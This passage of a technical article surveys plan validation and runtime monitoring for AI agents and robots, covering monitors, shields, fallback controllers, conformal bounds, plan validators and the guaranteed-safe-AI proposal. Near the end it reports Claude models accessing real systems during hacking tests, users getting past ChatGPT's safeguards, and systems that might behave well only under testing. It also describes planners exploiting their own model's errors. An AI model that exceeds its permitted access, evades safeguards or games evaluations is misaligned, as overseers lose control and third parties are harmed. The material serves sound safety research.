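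This search order lets PLANEX1 skip steps that are no longer needed and repeat steps that failed. If no kernel holds, PLANEX1 calls STRIPS with each kernel as a possible goal, because one or two extra steps are often enough to return to the original plan.

Fikes illustrates this with an anticipated run in which the robot has to push three boxes together. The robot's model puts the first box in the wrong place, omits another box and shows a closed door as open. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into the omitted box, adds it to the model and tries again. It then finds that the first box is already next to the second, so PLANEX1 skips the push. When the robot reaches the closed door, STRIPS finds a route through two other doors.

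Skipping steps can do harm if the monitor's facts are out of date. Suppose the administrator turns writes back on after the copy, and users change some data. The monitor works back from the goal and finds that the first kernel that holds is the one for `pause-writes`, so the agent pauses writes again. If the monitor still lists `copied` as true, all four conditions for `switch` now appear to hold, so the agent switches without copying again and loses the changes. If the monitor checks `copied` by comparing the two databases, it will find the copy out of date, and the agent will repeat it. A monitor should measure the facts it tests wherever possible, because the model's list of effects shows only what should have happened.

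A fixed order of steps can also make a monitor too strict. Suppose somebody else deletes the old database after the switch but before the agent resumes writes. None of the kernels in the table holds, so the agent has to replan, although it only needs to run `resume-writes`. Muise and colleagues avoid this by monitoring partial-order plans, which fix the order of two actions only where it matters. On planning-competition domains, their monitor was 2 to 17 times faster than a standard monitor for fixed sequences and up to 2.5 times more robust, meaning it could continue from more states without replanning.

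These monitors need observations in the same vocabulary as the plan. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, Wilkins (1984) states that this later planning system assumes new information arrives as predicates. A script can supply such facts about a database, but a robot with a camera needs other software to decide whether a door is open.

### What changes when the model is learned

Many robots now plan with a learned world model, often a neural network trained on recordings of earlier movements. The network predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It often represents states as latent vectors, long lists of numbers computed from camera images. Regression can't be used here because no file lists what each action requires. A monitor can still compare the predicted state with the observed one after each action, but somebody has to decide how large a difference is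 normal.

Small errors also accumulate as the model predicts further ahead. If the model gets each step exactly right with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, it gets all t steps right with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. With an error rate of 1%, this is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) also warns that a model can be accurate for single steps and still go wrong over a long plan.

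The training data may not cover the states that matter, either. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the planner determines which states the model has to make predictions for. A model may be very accurate on the recorded movements, but a planner looking for a better route will try movements that were not recorded.

### Plans that exploit the model's errors

Even a model whose errors average zero will usually be too optimistic about the plan a planner chooses. Suppose many candidate plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate is too low by 1.5 with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100, and 3.2 with 1,000.

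Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model and uses it to choose actions, call this "model exploitation". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a planner as "an adversarial consumer of its own model", because it looks for the action sequences with the highest predicted return.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how longer search affects a plan's success by executing the planner's best plan after every round. In one test, the agent had to get through a door between two rooms. The planner used the cross-entropy method, which sampled 300 action sequences in each round, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and concentrated the next round's samples around them. After 11 rounds, the best plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems. After 30 rounds it succeeded on 39%, and after 60 on 28%, while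 the predicted cost kept falling.

They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. The model's predicted cost distinguished failing plans from working ones no better than chance, as one would expect when the check uses the planner's own model. Restricting each action to the range in the training data helped on the two-room task but not on a robot-arm task, where the bad plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose results the model predicted wrongly.

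Tian and colleagues address this with a second, small network that infers actions from states. They train it on pairs of consecutive states from the recordings, then apply it to the states that the world model predicts for a candidate plan. If the inferred actions differ from the planned ones, the planner penalizes the plan. The models in these experiments predict one state for every five actions, and two states may determine only the sum of the actions between them, so the check compares sums. The check raised success on the two-room task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to the planning time. It is only partly independent of the world model, because both networks learn from the same recordings. The recordings for this task contained wrong position labels, and a world model retrained on corrected labels reached 82%.

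*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats the problem mathematically. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J_T(π) is the average return of policy π under model T. Two models T and T′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

so that each model prefers a different policy. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that change over time, the only exceptions are pairs of models that rank all policies identically, or pairs in which one model rates all policies the same. The theorem shows that such a disagreement exists, but not that a planner will find it or that it will cost much. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of the problem cannot arise.

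Some experiments have found little exploitation of the learned model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a two-link pendulum, probably because the planner looked only a few steps ahead and replanned after each step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners that used learned models. All of them overestimated returns by similar amounts, 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30. The planner that used only gradients overestimated the most at horizons of 20 and 30 steps, but the comparison found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with random sampling exploited the model more than one using sampling alone.

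Replanning does not always solve the problem. Even when the planner replanned, Tian and colleagues' check raised success on the robot-arm task from 70% to 81%. The effect varies so much that developers should measure it for their own planner. Tian and colleagues suggest executing the plan from every search round on about 50 problems and counting the problems where one round's plan succeeds but a later round's plan fails.

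### Monitors from a verified physical model

A learned controller can be much easier to check than to understand if somebody has written down the physics of its task. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive monitors from such a model, using a water tank as their example. The tank holds at most m litres and contains x. At least every ε seconds, a controller sets the flow f, in litres per second, with negative values for draining. The rule is

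−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

A proof shows that a controller that follows this rule always keeps the level between 0 and m. ModelPlex then converts the model into a formula that relates the measured values before and after each step, and proves that the formula is correct. The monitor only has to evaluate the formula, so the controller can be a neural network or a conventional program.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, contains 95, and gets a new flow setting every 10 seconds, so the highest permitted flow is 0.5 litres per second. If the controller requests 0.8, the total would reach 103 litres, so the monitor rejects the request and a fallback action takes over. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) places this monitor between the controller and the valves so that it can stop a bad decision before the valves act on it.

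Another monitor checks whether the physical system behaves as the model predicts. If a tank contains 60 litres and water flows in at 0.5 litres per second, it should contain 65 litres after 10 seconds. A reading of 68 means that water is coming in from somewhere else or that the sensor is wrong. Either way, the proof no longer applies, and the fallback takes over.

As long as every check passes, the proof of safety applies to the actual run. If the system doesn't fit the model, Mitsch and Platzer write, "all bets are off". Once a check of the physics has failed, the fallback is guaranteed to work only if there is a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. For example, no monitor can prevent an overflow if an unknown pipe could fill the tank between two measurements.

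Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a neural network that drives a car on a motorway. They proved that if the controller meets their conditions, the car never collides with the car ahead or behind, however long the trip. The proof assumes a single straight lane, cars that never reverse, known limits on speed, acceleration and braking, and a maximum time between the controller's decisions.

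They also used the conditions to search two trained networks for every situation in which the network would act unsafely, and found many. The networks acted unsafely partly because the simulator in which they had learned to drive did not match the written specification. The researchers discovered this mismatch only because they had a model that was separate from the simulator.

### Shields

When a monitor rejects an action, the fallback usually replaces it with a very cautious one. But a neural network often gives a probability for each possible action, and the second most probable action may be safe. A shield removes the unsafe actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. Prebet and colleagues describe a version called Justified Speculative Control, which uses the conditions from ModelPlex and takes the permitted action with the highest probability.

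Suppose a network assigns a probability of 60% to accelerating, 30% to holding speed and 10% to braking, but accelerating would bring the car too close to the one ahead. The shield selects holding speed, whereas a simple fallback might have braked. Developers can also use the shield during training, so that the network learns without having to try the forbidden actions.

The shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, on three assumptions. The rule has to express what people mean by safe, the model has to predict the consequences of each action correctly, and every state the agent can reach has to leave it at least one permitted action. The water tank meets the last condition because a flow of zero is always allowed. Meeting that condition doesn't guarantee progress towards the goal, however. In the database migration, the agent can always do nothing, but if it has paused writes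 and the shield then blocks everything it proposes, users stay locked out, even though no data is lost.

### Switching to a trusted controller

In the Simplex arrangement, a complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly takes over when a monitor detects that the system is close to a state from which the simple controller could no longer recover it. Mitsch and Platzer place the ModelPlex monitor in this arrangement.

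The hard part is to switch early enough. Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The monitor checks every half second, the neural network can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the trusted controller can brake at 6 m/s². In the worst case, the network accelerates until the next check:

- The car covers 15.25 metres in that half second and reaches 31 m/s.
- It then needs 31²/(2 × 6), or about 80 metres, to stop.

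The trusted controller must therefore take over if the obstacle is less than about 95 metres away. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 135 metres. A monitor designed for a dry road would then switch too late, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 18 m/s. The system is safe only if the trusted controller works from every state in which the monitor may switch to it, and if the assumed limits, such as the minimum braking power, hold. Prebet and colleagues therefore let braking power vary in their proof, down to a guaranteed minimum.

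Some actions remove the fallback. Before the switch, the company can abandon the migration by turning writes back on at the old server, but after `delete-old` it no longer can. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) likewise limits recovery by a fallback to bad decisions that have had no permanent physical effect, for instance because the monitor discarded them before they reached the motors. The checks on `delete-old` must therefore come before the command runs.

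### Statistical bounds on prediction errors

If nobody can write down the physics or a formal rule, a monitor can use the model's past errors to estimate how large a deviation is normal. Conformal prediction does this with a statistical guarantee.

Suppose the company has a learned model that predicts how long a copy will take. It collects 99 copies that the model has not seen in training and records by how many minutes each one overran the prediction. It wants an alarm threshold that an ordinary copy exceeds at most 5% of the time. With n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest error, where

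k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95

If the 95th smallest error is 12 minutes and the model predicts 40 minutes for tonight's copy, the monitor raises an alarm after 52.

The proof is by ranking tonight's error together with the 99 old ones. If all 100 come from the same conditions, tonight's is equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old errors only if it ranks 96th to 100th, which has a 5 in 100 chance. Ties can only lower that chance.

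The argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a poor model gets a high threshold, which may be useless. It assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration data. A particular set of 99 may contain unusually small errors, and there is about a 2.5% chance that the true miss rate for its threshold is above 10%.

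A 5% miss rate at each step is too high for a plan with many predictions. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 100%. To keep that chance below 5% by dividing it equally among the steps, the company would need a miss rate of 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 calibration errors. It is usually better to use the largest error in each complete run as one calibration value. With 99 past runs, this limits the chance of any miss in a new run to 5%.

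The bound limits how often the prediction is off by more than the threshold, but someone still has to work out whether a deviation of that size is safe. If the maintenance window closes after 50 minutes, a copy that may take 52 is too risky, even though the bound is correct.

The guarantee lapses when the agent's choices change the data. Suppose the company has 20 databases to move, all of which really take equally long, and the model's errors for them are independent. At random, each has a 5% chance of overrunning its prediction by more than 12 minutes. But if the planner picks the one with the shortest predicted time, it picks the one that the model underestimates most. The chance that this copy overruns by more than 12 minutes is

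1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The model and the databases are the same, and only the way of choosing among them has changed. This is another case of model exploitation, and here it makes both the plan and the monitor's threshold fail.

The company can restore the guarantee by calibrating on copies that the same planner chose in the same way. It has to recalibrate whenever it retrains the planner, because the new planner may exploit different errors. It could also raise the threshold after every miss and lower it slightly after every success. This can control the share of misses over a long period, but gives no such assurance for tonight's copy.

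### Certifying parts of an agent's world model

When nobody can inspect an agent's model, researchers can try to infer the agent's predictions from its choices. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this one transition at a time in *World Models in Pieces*, and call the result structural certification. A transition here is the probability P that an action taken in one state leads to a particular next state, for example that pushing a door opens it.

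They offer the agent a choice of two goals: to get exactly r successes in n tries, or exactly r + 1. The agent's first action reveals which goal it has chosen. If the door opens 72% of the time and the agent has nine tries, seven successes are the likeliest result. A well-informed agent will prefer the higher number until r reaches 7, and then the lower one. From the value r* at which the choice changes, the researchers calculate

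P̂ = (r* + 0.5)/(n + 1)

which is 0.75 in this case. More tries give a finer estimate. Let δ be the agent's failure rate, so that its chance of reaching each test goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Lu and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

With n = 100, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the estimate is within 0.8 percentage points of the truth. With δ = 0.1, the bound is 3.7 points, so the method guarantees a much more accurate estimate when the agent is nearly perfect on the test goals.

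The researchers tested their method on ten simulated agents, each trained on 4,000 random moves in a world with 20 states. With 100 tries, the new bound on the error was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from an earlier theorem. In a maze with 625 states, an agent easily found a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but often went round in circles when the targets were a pen and paper placed at uncertified ones. The maze test illustrates the idea with two tasks and doesn't measure how often certification predicts success.

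To decide which transitions to certify, the method needs the true value of P or a reliable estimate from a simulator or logs. Lu and colleagues also prove that an agent's behaviour alone is not enough, because if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks good. The method therefore needs an outside measurement, just as checking a written plan needs an independent model. The theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can observe the whole state, which excludes most agents built on language models.

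### World models written as code

A world model can also be a program that a language model writes and other software tests. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the company Quome and several other organisations. A language model receives the rules of a small world in plain English and writes a function that computes the next state. The system accepts the function if it has the right form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking any declared invariants. A second language model can also review the function.

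The researchers compared two ways of using a small language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In one, it wrote the program once. In the other, it predicted every next state itself from the same rules. They ran each version for 20 steps on eight sequences of actions in each of three worlds:

| World | Exact runs with code | Exact runs with step-by-step prediction | Average step of the first wrong prediction |
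|---|---|---|---|
| Shared orchard | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 11.2 |
| Software project | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.4 |
| Hospital triage | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.0 |

A correct program does not accumulate errors, however long the run. In the software project, the program was also about 47,000 times faster than the language model. But the system wrote only one program for each world, so the 24 perfect runs are evidence about only three programs. The comparison also favours code because the rules were already available in words, so it shows little about video or robot models that have to learn the rules from observation.

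The system's tests are weaker than the word "verified" suggests. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the programs, the system accepted every one, although none handled all the cases correctly. An invariant such as "the number of patients is never negative" won't catch a program that treats patients in the wrong order. For a domain like the database migration, the company would still have to test the program in the same ways as a PDDL file. At least people can read the code and look for a missing condition, which they can't do with a latent vector.

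Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes to combine learning and verification in one agent. This aim is close to that of guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that seeks proofs of safety relative to a world model. The agent would continually measure how far its learned model departs from the real environment and trust the model only where the measured error is small. In an unfamiliar situation, a language model would write a new world model as a program, and a model checker would test it against the specification and return any counterexample.

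In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe but has no data on the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has observed it. The paper presents this as a research agenda, without an implementation or experiments. One open problem it lists is that current estimates of a model's error often assume a fixed set of data or a fully explored environment.

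## What can be checked on the web, in software and in other open settings

The company could describe its migration with six facts and six actions because its engineers knew what the job involved. An agent with a web browser can press any button on any site, but almost no site publishes a domain file listing what each button requires and changes. Parts of an outside model often still exist, and what a passed check establishes depends on which parts are available.

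### Complete, partial and missing models

Games and formal puzzles have a complete independent model because their rules define the domain. If a program checks a Sokoban solution against the rules and confirms it, the solution will work, since nothing outside the rules can affect the result. Plans are harder to check in games with an opponent, because the rules determine which moves are legal but not which ones the opponent will choose.

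Most office and software work has a partial model. A schema, for example, is a machine-readable list of the calls that a tool or application programming interface (API) accepts, with the type of each argument. A staging copy is a spare version of a live system, like the company's two spare servers. A digital twin is a simulation of a physical machine that is kept up to date with sensor readings.

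| Outside model | Example | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or API schema | A `delete_server` call needs a server's name | The call is well formed | Whether it names the right server |
| Database constraint | Every invoice must belong to a customer | The change keeps to this rule | Whether the invoice is correct |
| Permission rules | The agent's account may not delete backups | The account may take this action | Whether anybody wants it |
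| Staging copy | The plan runs on spare servers | The plan worked on the copy | Any difference between the copy and the live system |
| Digital twin | A simulated pump handles a new flow setting | The plan works in the simulation | Wear, leaks and whatever else the simulation omits |

The web also has a little structure that a checker can use. Browsers normally fetch a page with a GET request, which under the HTTP standard should not change anything that matters on the server. They submit many forms with a POST request, which may change something. A checker can therefore let an agent read freely and stop it before it submits a form. This works only on sites that follow the standard, and the request type doesn't show what a particular form will do.

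A checker has almost no model of effects for negotiation, original research or unfamiliar physical work. The result of an offer depends on what the other side wants and may be hiding, and researchers run experiments largely because they don't already know the effects. A checker can still enforce a spending limit, a ban on certain chemicals or a maximum force for a robot's arm. A plan that passes stays within those limits but may achieve nothing.

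### The qualification problem

A partial model can't be completed by adding rules until nothing is missing. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, explained why in a 1980 paper, using the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks have to be present and unbroken, and they have to fit each other. However many requirements one adds, somebody can always think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

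The company's table lists three preconditions for the database action `copy`, but the action also needs a working network, enough disk space, a password that hasn't expired, and compatible software and uninterrupted power on both servers. Confirming any of these conditions depends on further conditions. For example, a report of free disk space is useful only if the program that measures it works.

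McCarthy proposed circumscription, a form of reasoning in which one assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. For example, one concludes that a boat will cross a river, and withdraws the conclusion on learning that an oar is missing. A PDDL validator relies on a similar assumption when it accepts an action because the listed preconditions hold, so in an open setting a "valid" plan is one that meets no obstacle anyone has written down.

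### Proving that something will not happen

Forgotten preconditions are much less of a problem for a proof that a plan avoids some disaster. They make the model too permissive, so it includes impossible runs as well as the real ones. If none of these runs reaches a forbidden state, no real run does.

To state this exactly, let T be the set of real transitions (s, a, s′), where action a can lead from state s to state s′, and let T̂ be the set of transitions that the model allows. The model over-approximates reality if T ⊆ T̂. Both start from the same initial state, and each real step is also a step in the model, so by induction

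Reach(T) ⊆ Reach(T̂)

where Reach is the set of states that some sequence of steps can produce. If Reach(T̂) contains no forbidden state, neither does Reach(T). A proof of success does not carry over in the same way, because the plan may rely on a step that is in T̂ but not in T.

Forgotten effects are more serious, because they can leave real transitions out of the model. For example, the company's original table doesn't record that resuming writes early makes the copy out of date. A partial model used to prove safety can leave out most of the world, but it has to include everything that could cause the forbidden state.

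Suppose the company wants to be sure it never loses a change a user has saved. It writes a deliberately pessimistic model in which any action may fail silently, `switch` may go ahead without the data, and people may turn writes on or off at any time. Even the best six-step plan is unsafe under this model, because `copy` may have done nothing by the time `delete-old` runs.

The company then adds a safeguard. The old server rejects `delete-old` unless it has blocked all writes to its database and confirmed that every change recorded there has also reached the new one. Every run is now safe, whatever plan the agent follows, as long as the safeguard works and nothing else can delete data. The proof doesn't depend on how the copying tool works or on what users do.

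This proof does not show that the migration will finish, because in the pessimistic model `copy` may fail every time, leaving the old database where it is. The safeguard also does not help the nightly billing job, which still fails once the old server's database is gone, even though the data it needs has survived.

Pessimistic models also reject many good plans. The company could reduce these false rejects by studying the copying tool until it can rule out some of the failures, but changing the setting, as the safeguard does, is often easier. Removing the agent's permission to delete backups takes a few minutes, and afterwards nobody has to predict when the agent might delete them.

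### How much of a plan the model covers

A check of success needs every step that matters, so gaps add up quickly. If the independent model covers a share c of an agent's steps, and the gaps fall independently, it covers all n steps of a plan with probability cⁿ. With 95% coverage and 20 steps, this is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Only 36% of the plans are fully covered. The table gives the figure for other values.

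| Steps covered | 5-step plans fully covered | 20-step plans | 50-step plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |

In real work, uncovered steps probably cluster in a few plans. If 100 plans of 20 steps each contain 100 uncovered steps, 95% of the steps are covered. If all the uncovered steps belong to five unusual plans, the other 95 plans are fully covered. The company should therefore count fully covered plans directly.

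The position of the gap in a plan also matters. If gaps are independent, an average of about 12 of the 20 steps come before the first uncovered one. After that step, a careful validator has to treat every fact the step might have changed as unknown, and it cannot pass a later action that requires one of those facts until somebody observes that fact. Permission rules can limit how many facts become unknown. If the uncovered step uses an account that can change only the staff calendar, the validator's facts about the servers still hold.

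A single percentage can also obscure which actions are missing. The steps missing from a model with 95% coverage may all be harmless searches, or they may include every payment. Coverage of irreversible actions is therefore worth reporting separately.

### What to do with an action outside the model

When an agent proposes an action that the model doesn't describe, the program that runs the check has four choices:

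| Choice | Where it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The action could do lasting harm and nobody is available to judge it | Good plans fail |
| Ask a person | The person knows something that the model lacks | Staff time, and careless approvals if there are many questions |
| Try it in a copy | The action affects only systems that somebody can copy | Building the copy and keeping it up to date |
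| Let it pass and record it | Somebody can undo the action | Harm that happens before anyone reads the record |

Suppose the company's agents produce 1,000 plans a day, each with 20 steps, and the model covers 95% of the steps. On average, each plan has one uncovered step. If the program refuses every such step, about 640 plans fail. If it asks a person instead, people have to answer 1,000 questions a day, which takes 33 hours at two minutes each. They would soon stop reading the questions closely. Raising coverage to 99.5% cuts the number of questions to 100 a day.

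Copies have limits that more money doesn't remove. The company can rehearse a change to its own servers, but not a customer's reaction to an email or another firm's handling of a payment. Developers often replace outside services with stand-ins, which respond as the developers expect.

A sensible program would combine the choices. It could let the agent read and record what it read, rehearse changes to the company's own systems, ask a person about payments and messages, and refuse deletions outside working hours. The answers can then extend the model, but 50 approvals of the same action show only that staff were willing to allow it. Somebody still has to check what happened afterwards before adding the action's effects to the domain file.

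### What "plan validation" means in current agents

Many developers of agents now advertise a step that validates plans. Some of these steps check only that a plan has the right format. Ozaki and Patel (2026), in *SPIN*, describe such a system for the maintenance of industrial equipment. A language model writes a plan as four lists, which give each step's task, the software agent that will carry it out, the earlier steps it depends on and its expected output. The validator checks four things:

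- The lists have the same length.
- The steps have consecutive numbers.
- Each step depends only on earlier steps.
- Each agent's name is on a list of permitted names.

If a plan fails validation, the language model gets the errors and tries again. The results varied greatly between models. With the validator's help, the share of plans in the right format rose from 69.5% to 100% for the 141 plans from Llama 4 Maverick, but only from 2.1% to 17.0% for a GPT-OSS model. It hardly changed for two other models.

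The faulty migration `start-new`, `copy`, `switch`, `delete-old` would pass this check if the language model numbered the steps correctly and made each depend on the one before. The validator has no information about what copying requires. It can't find a missing dependency either, because the language model declares the dependencies itself.

SPIN can also stop early. A language model predicts the result of the steps so far, and a language-model critic judges whether that result already answers the user's request. Over 261 scenarios, this cut the number of tasks carried out from 1,061 to 623, while the share accomplished rose from 63.8% to 70.6%. These savings are useful but don't show how well SPIN detects bad plans. Ozaki and Patel report how many plans pass the format check, but not how many bad plans it stops or good ones it refuses.

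Other systems use a language model to check whether the plan makes sense. *AgenticData* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers questions about a company's data, and reports that banks and power grid companies use it. The system turns each question into a tree of operations, such as filtering, joining and sorting tables, and checks the tree in several ways before running it. One check uses a language model to look for logical errors, such as a missing sort when a user asks for the ten largest customers. This is outside review only in the weak sense that a separate model call does it, and it has the same limits found in the self-review experiments.

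AgenticData's check of column names is much closer to classical plan validation. The program starts from the real tables' schemas, works out which columns each operation would produce, and checks that the next operation uses only columns that exist. The columns an operation needs act as its preconditions, and those it produces act as its effects. For database queries, the system also uses the database's EXPLAIN command, which reports how the database would run a query. These checks catch columns that the language model has invented, but if a plan adds up the wrong existing column, only the language model's review can catch the mistake.

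Existing tools can cause the same difficulty. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on planning tasks with two to ten extra tools that resembled the useful ones but were irrelevant. The share of GPT-5's complete plans that a language-model judge marked correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 79.3% to 67.0%. A schema check may miss a call to an irrelevant tool, because the call can still match that tool's schema.

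The benchmark also includes 400 tasks that the researchers made unsolvable, in four ways. A model should refuse them. The table shows how often three of the models refused and the range across all 12.

| Why the task is unsolvable | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Range for all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory requirements | 80% | 77% | 72% | 60–80% |
| Missing information | 40% | 65% | 19% | 6–65% |
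| A necessary tool removed | 75% | 75% | 16% | 2–75% |
| An image that the model cannot see | 89% | 11% | 53% | 11–89% |

The models usually detected contradictions within a request, which they could do from the request alone. They were much less reliable when something was missing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. A schema check would help in part, because it rejects every call to a tool that doesn't exist. It would not detect a plausible customer number that the agent had made up to fill a gap, or an existing tool used for a purpose it doesn't serve.

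An explicit transition model, such as a PDDL domain file, can detect more. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used hidden PDDL files in this way, but their tasks were small and artificial. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) announces a project that aims to use such models for ordinary business. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker plan to describe business processes as probabilistic models and analyse AI systems for them with PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. Such a model could, for example, give the chance that a company pays an invoice twice. The announcement describes plans, so it includes no detection rates.

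Applied to the four-step migration, the different kinds of validation would give these results:

| Kind of check | Where the verdict comes from | Does it catch the missing pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Format, as in SPIN | Fixed rules about lists and names | No |
| Logic, as in AgenticData | A language model's judgement | Only if the language model knows the copying tool |
| Schema, as in AgenticData | The real tables and tools | No |
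| Explicit transition model | A domain file with the company's full table | Yes |

Someone buying an agent can ask the supplier what result the plan validator returns for a plan in which every call is well formed but one step comes too early.

### A wrong assumption about the setting

A check can also fail because the agent's environment differs from the one its instructions describe. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. According to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026), the models assumed they were in a simulation with no internet access because their instructions said so. In fact, they had a working internet connection, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a misconfiguration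 in a third party's test environment.

In planning terms, this was an error in the initial state, and a validator that relied on the same instructions would have made the same error. A test script could have found the connection before each run by trying to reach a public website from inside the environment. If the network had allowed connections only to a list of machines that belonged to the exercise, it would have blocked the outside addresses even if nobody had noticed the connection.

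### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of checking to AI systems that affect much of the outside world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful systems should provide three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
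- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on probability to show that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The world model corresponds to a domain file, the specification to a rule about forbidden states, and the verifier to a validator or model checker. The AI system can remain a black box, since the verifier need only check its outputs. Under the definition, the world model should include every future effect that bears on the specification and, if feasible, over-approximate those effects, but it need not be a complete model of the world.

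Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models that scientists already trust |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
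| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Many learned world models that robots use are at Level 1, and a domain file that the company's engineers have audited resembles Level 3. Level 5 suits claims about a program's output alone, for example, that a sorting program always returns a sorted list. A single system can mix levels, with stronger models of its sensors than of the people around it.

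The first argument for the proposal is that tests can miss problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A system might also behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. Engineers in other fields have successfully moved from trial and error to calculation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

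The proposal works best in domains that people have built, because their rules are largely known. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme. Its researchers used software with proofs of correctness, including a small operating-system core called seL4, on real vehicles such as a manned helicopter. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert teams. Such proofs have historically taken far more effort as systems grow, but AI might now reduce that effort.

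### Is the world too complicated to model?

The most obvious objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough, because it is chaotic and full of people. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to this.

They reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps under the model, then it is safe in reality with a probability of at least

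(1 − ε)ⁿ

This makes the guarantee accurate, but it weakens over many steps, as a learned model's predictions do. A guarantee of 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence from observation alone would take about 300,000 independent steps without an error. Those steps would also have to resemble the ones the AI system will take, which model exploitation makes less likely.

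They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be predicting the world well. This doesn't follow so easily, because a harmful plan needs accurate predictions along only one path, while a proof of safety has to cover every path. An auditor also can't use a prediction inside a neural network until somebody can turn it into a model that people can read.

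The last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is the strongest of the three replies. People can test explicit assumptions, but it doesn't follow that writing out all the necessary ones is practical. Backups, spending limits and slow approval of irreversible actions also rest on assumptions, but on fewer, and a company can test most of them in an afternoon.

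Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest listing a set of things that people might do and proving that a plan is safe for all of them. The company's pessimistic model is an example, since it allowed for people turning writes on at any time. With a wider set, the verifier will reject a larger number of useful plans. For an AI system that advises millions of people, a set wide enough to be safe might rule out almost everything the system could say.

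Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on details of human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out. The specification may be as hard to write as the model. A rule that a robot must not hit anybody is fairly easy to express, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm and a model detailed enough to predict what each reader will do with the advice.

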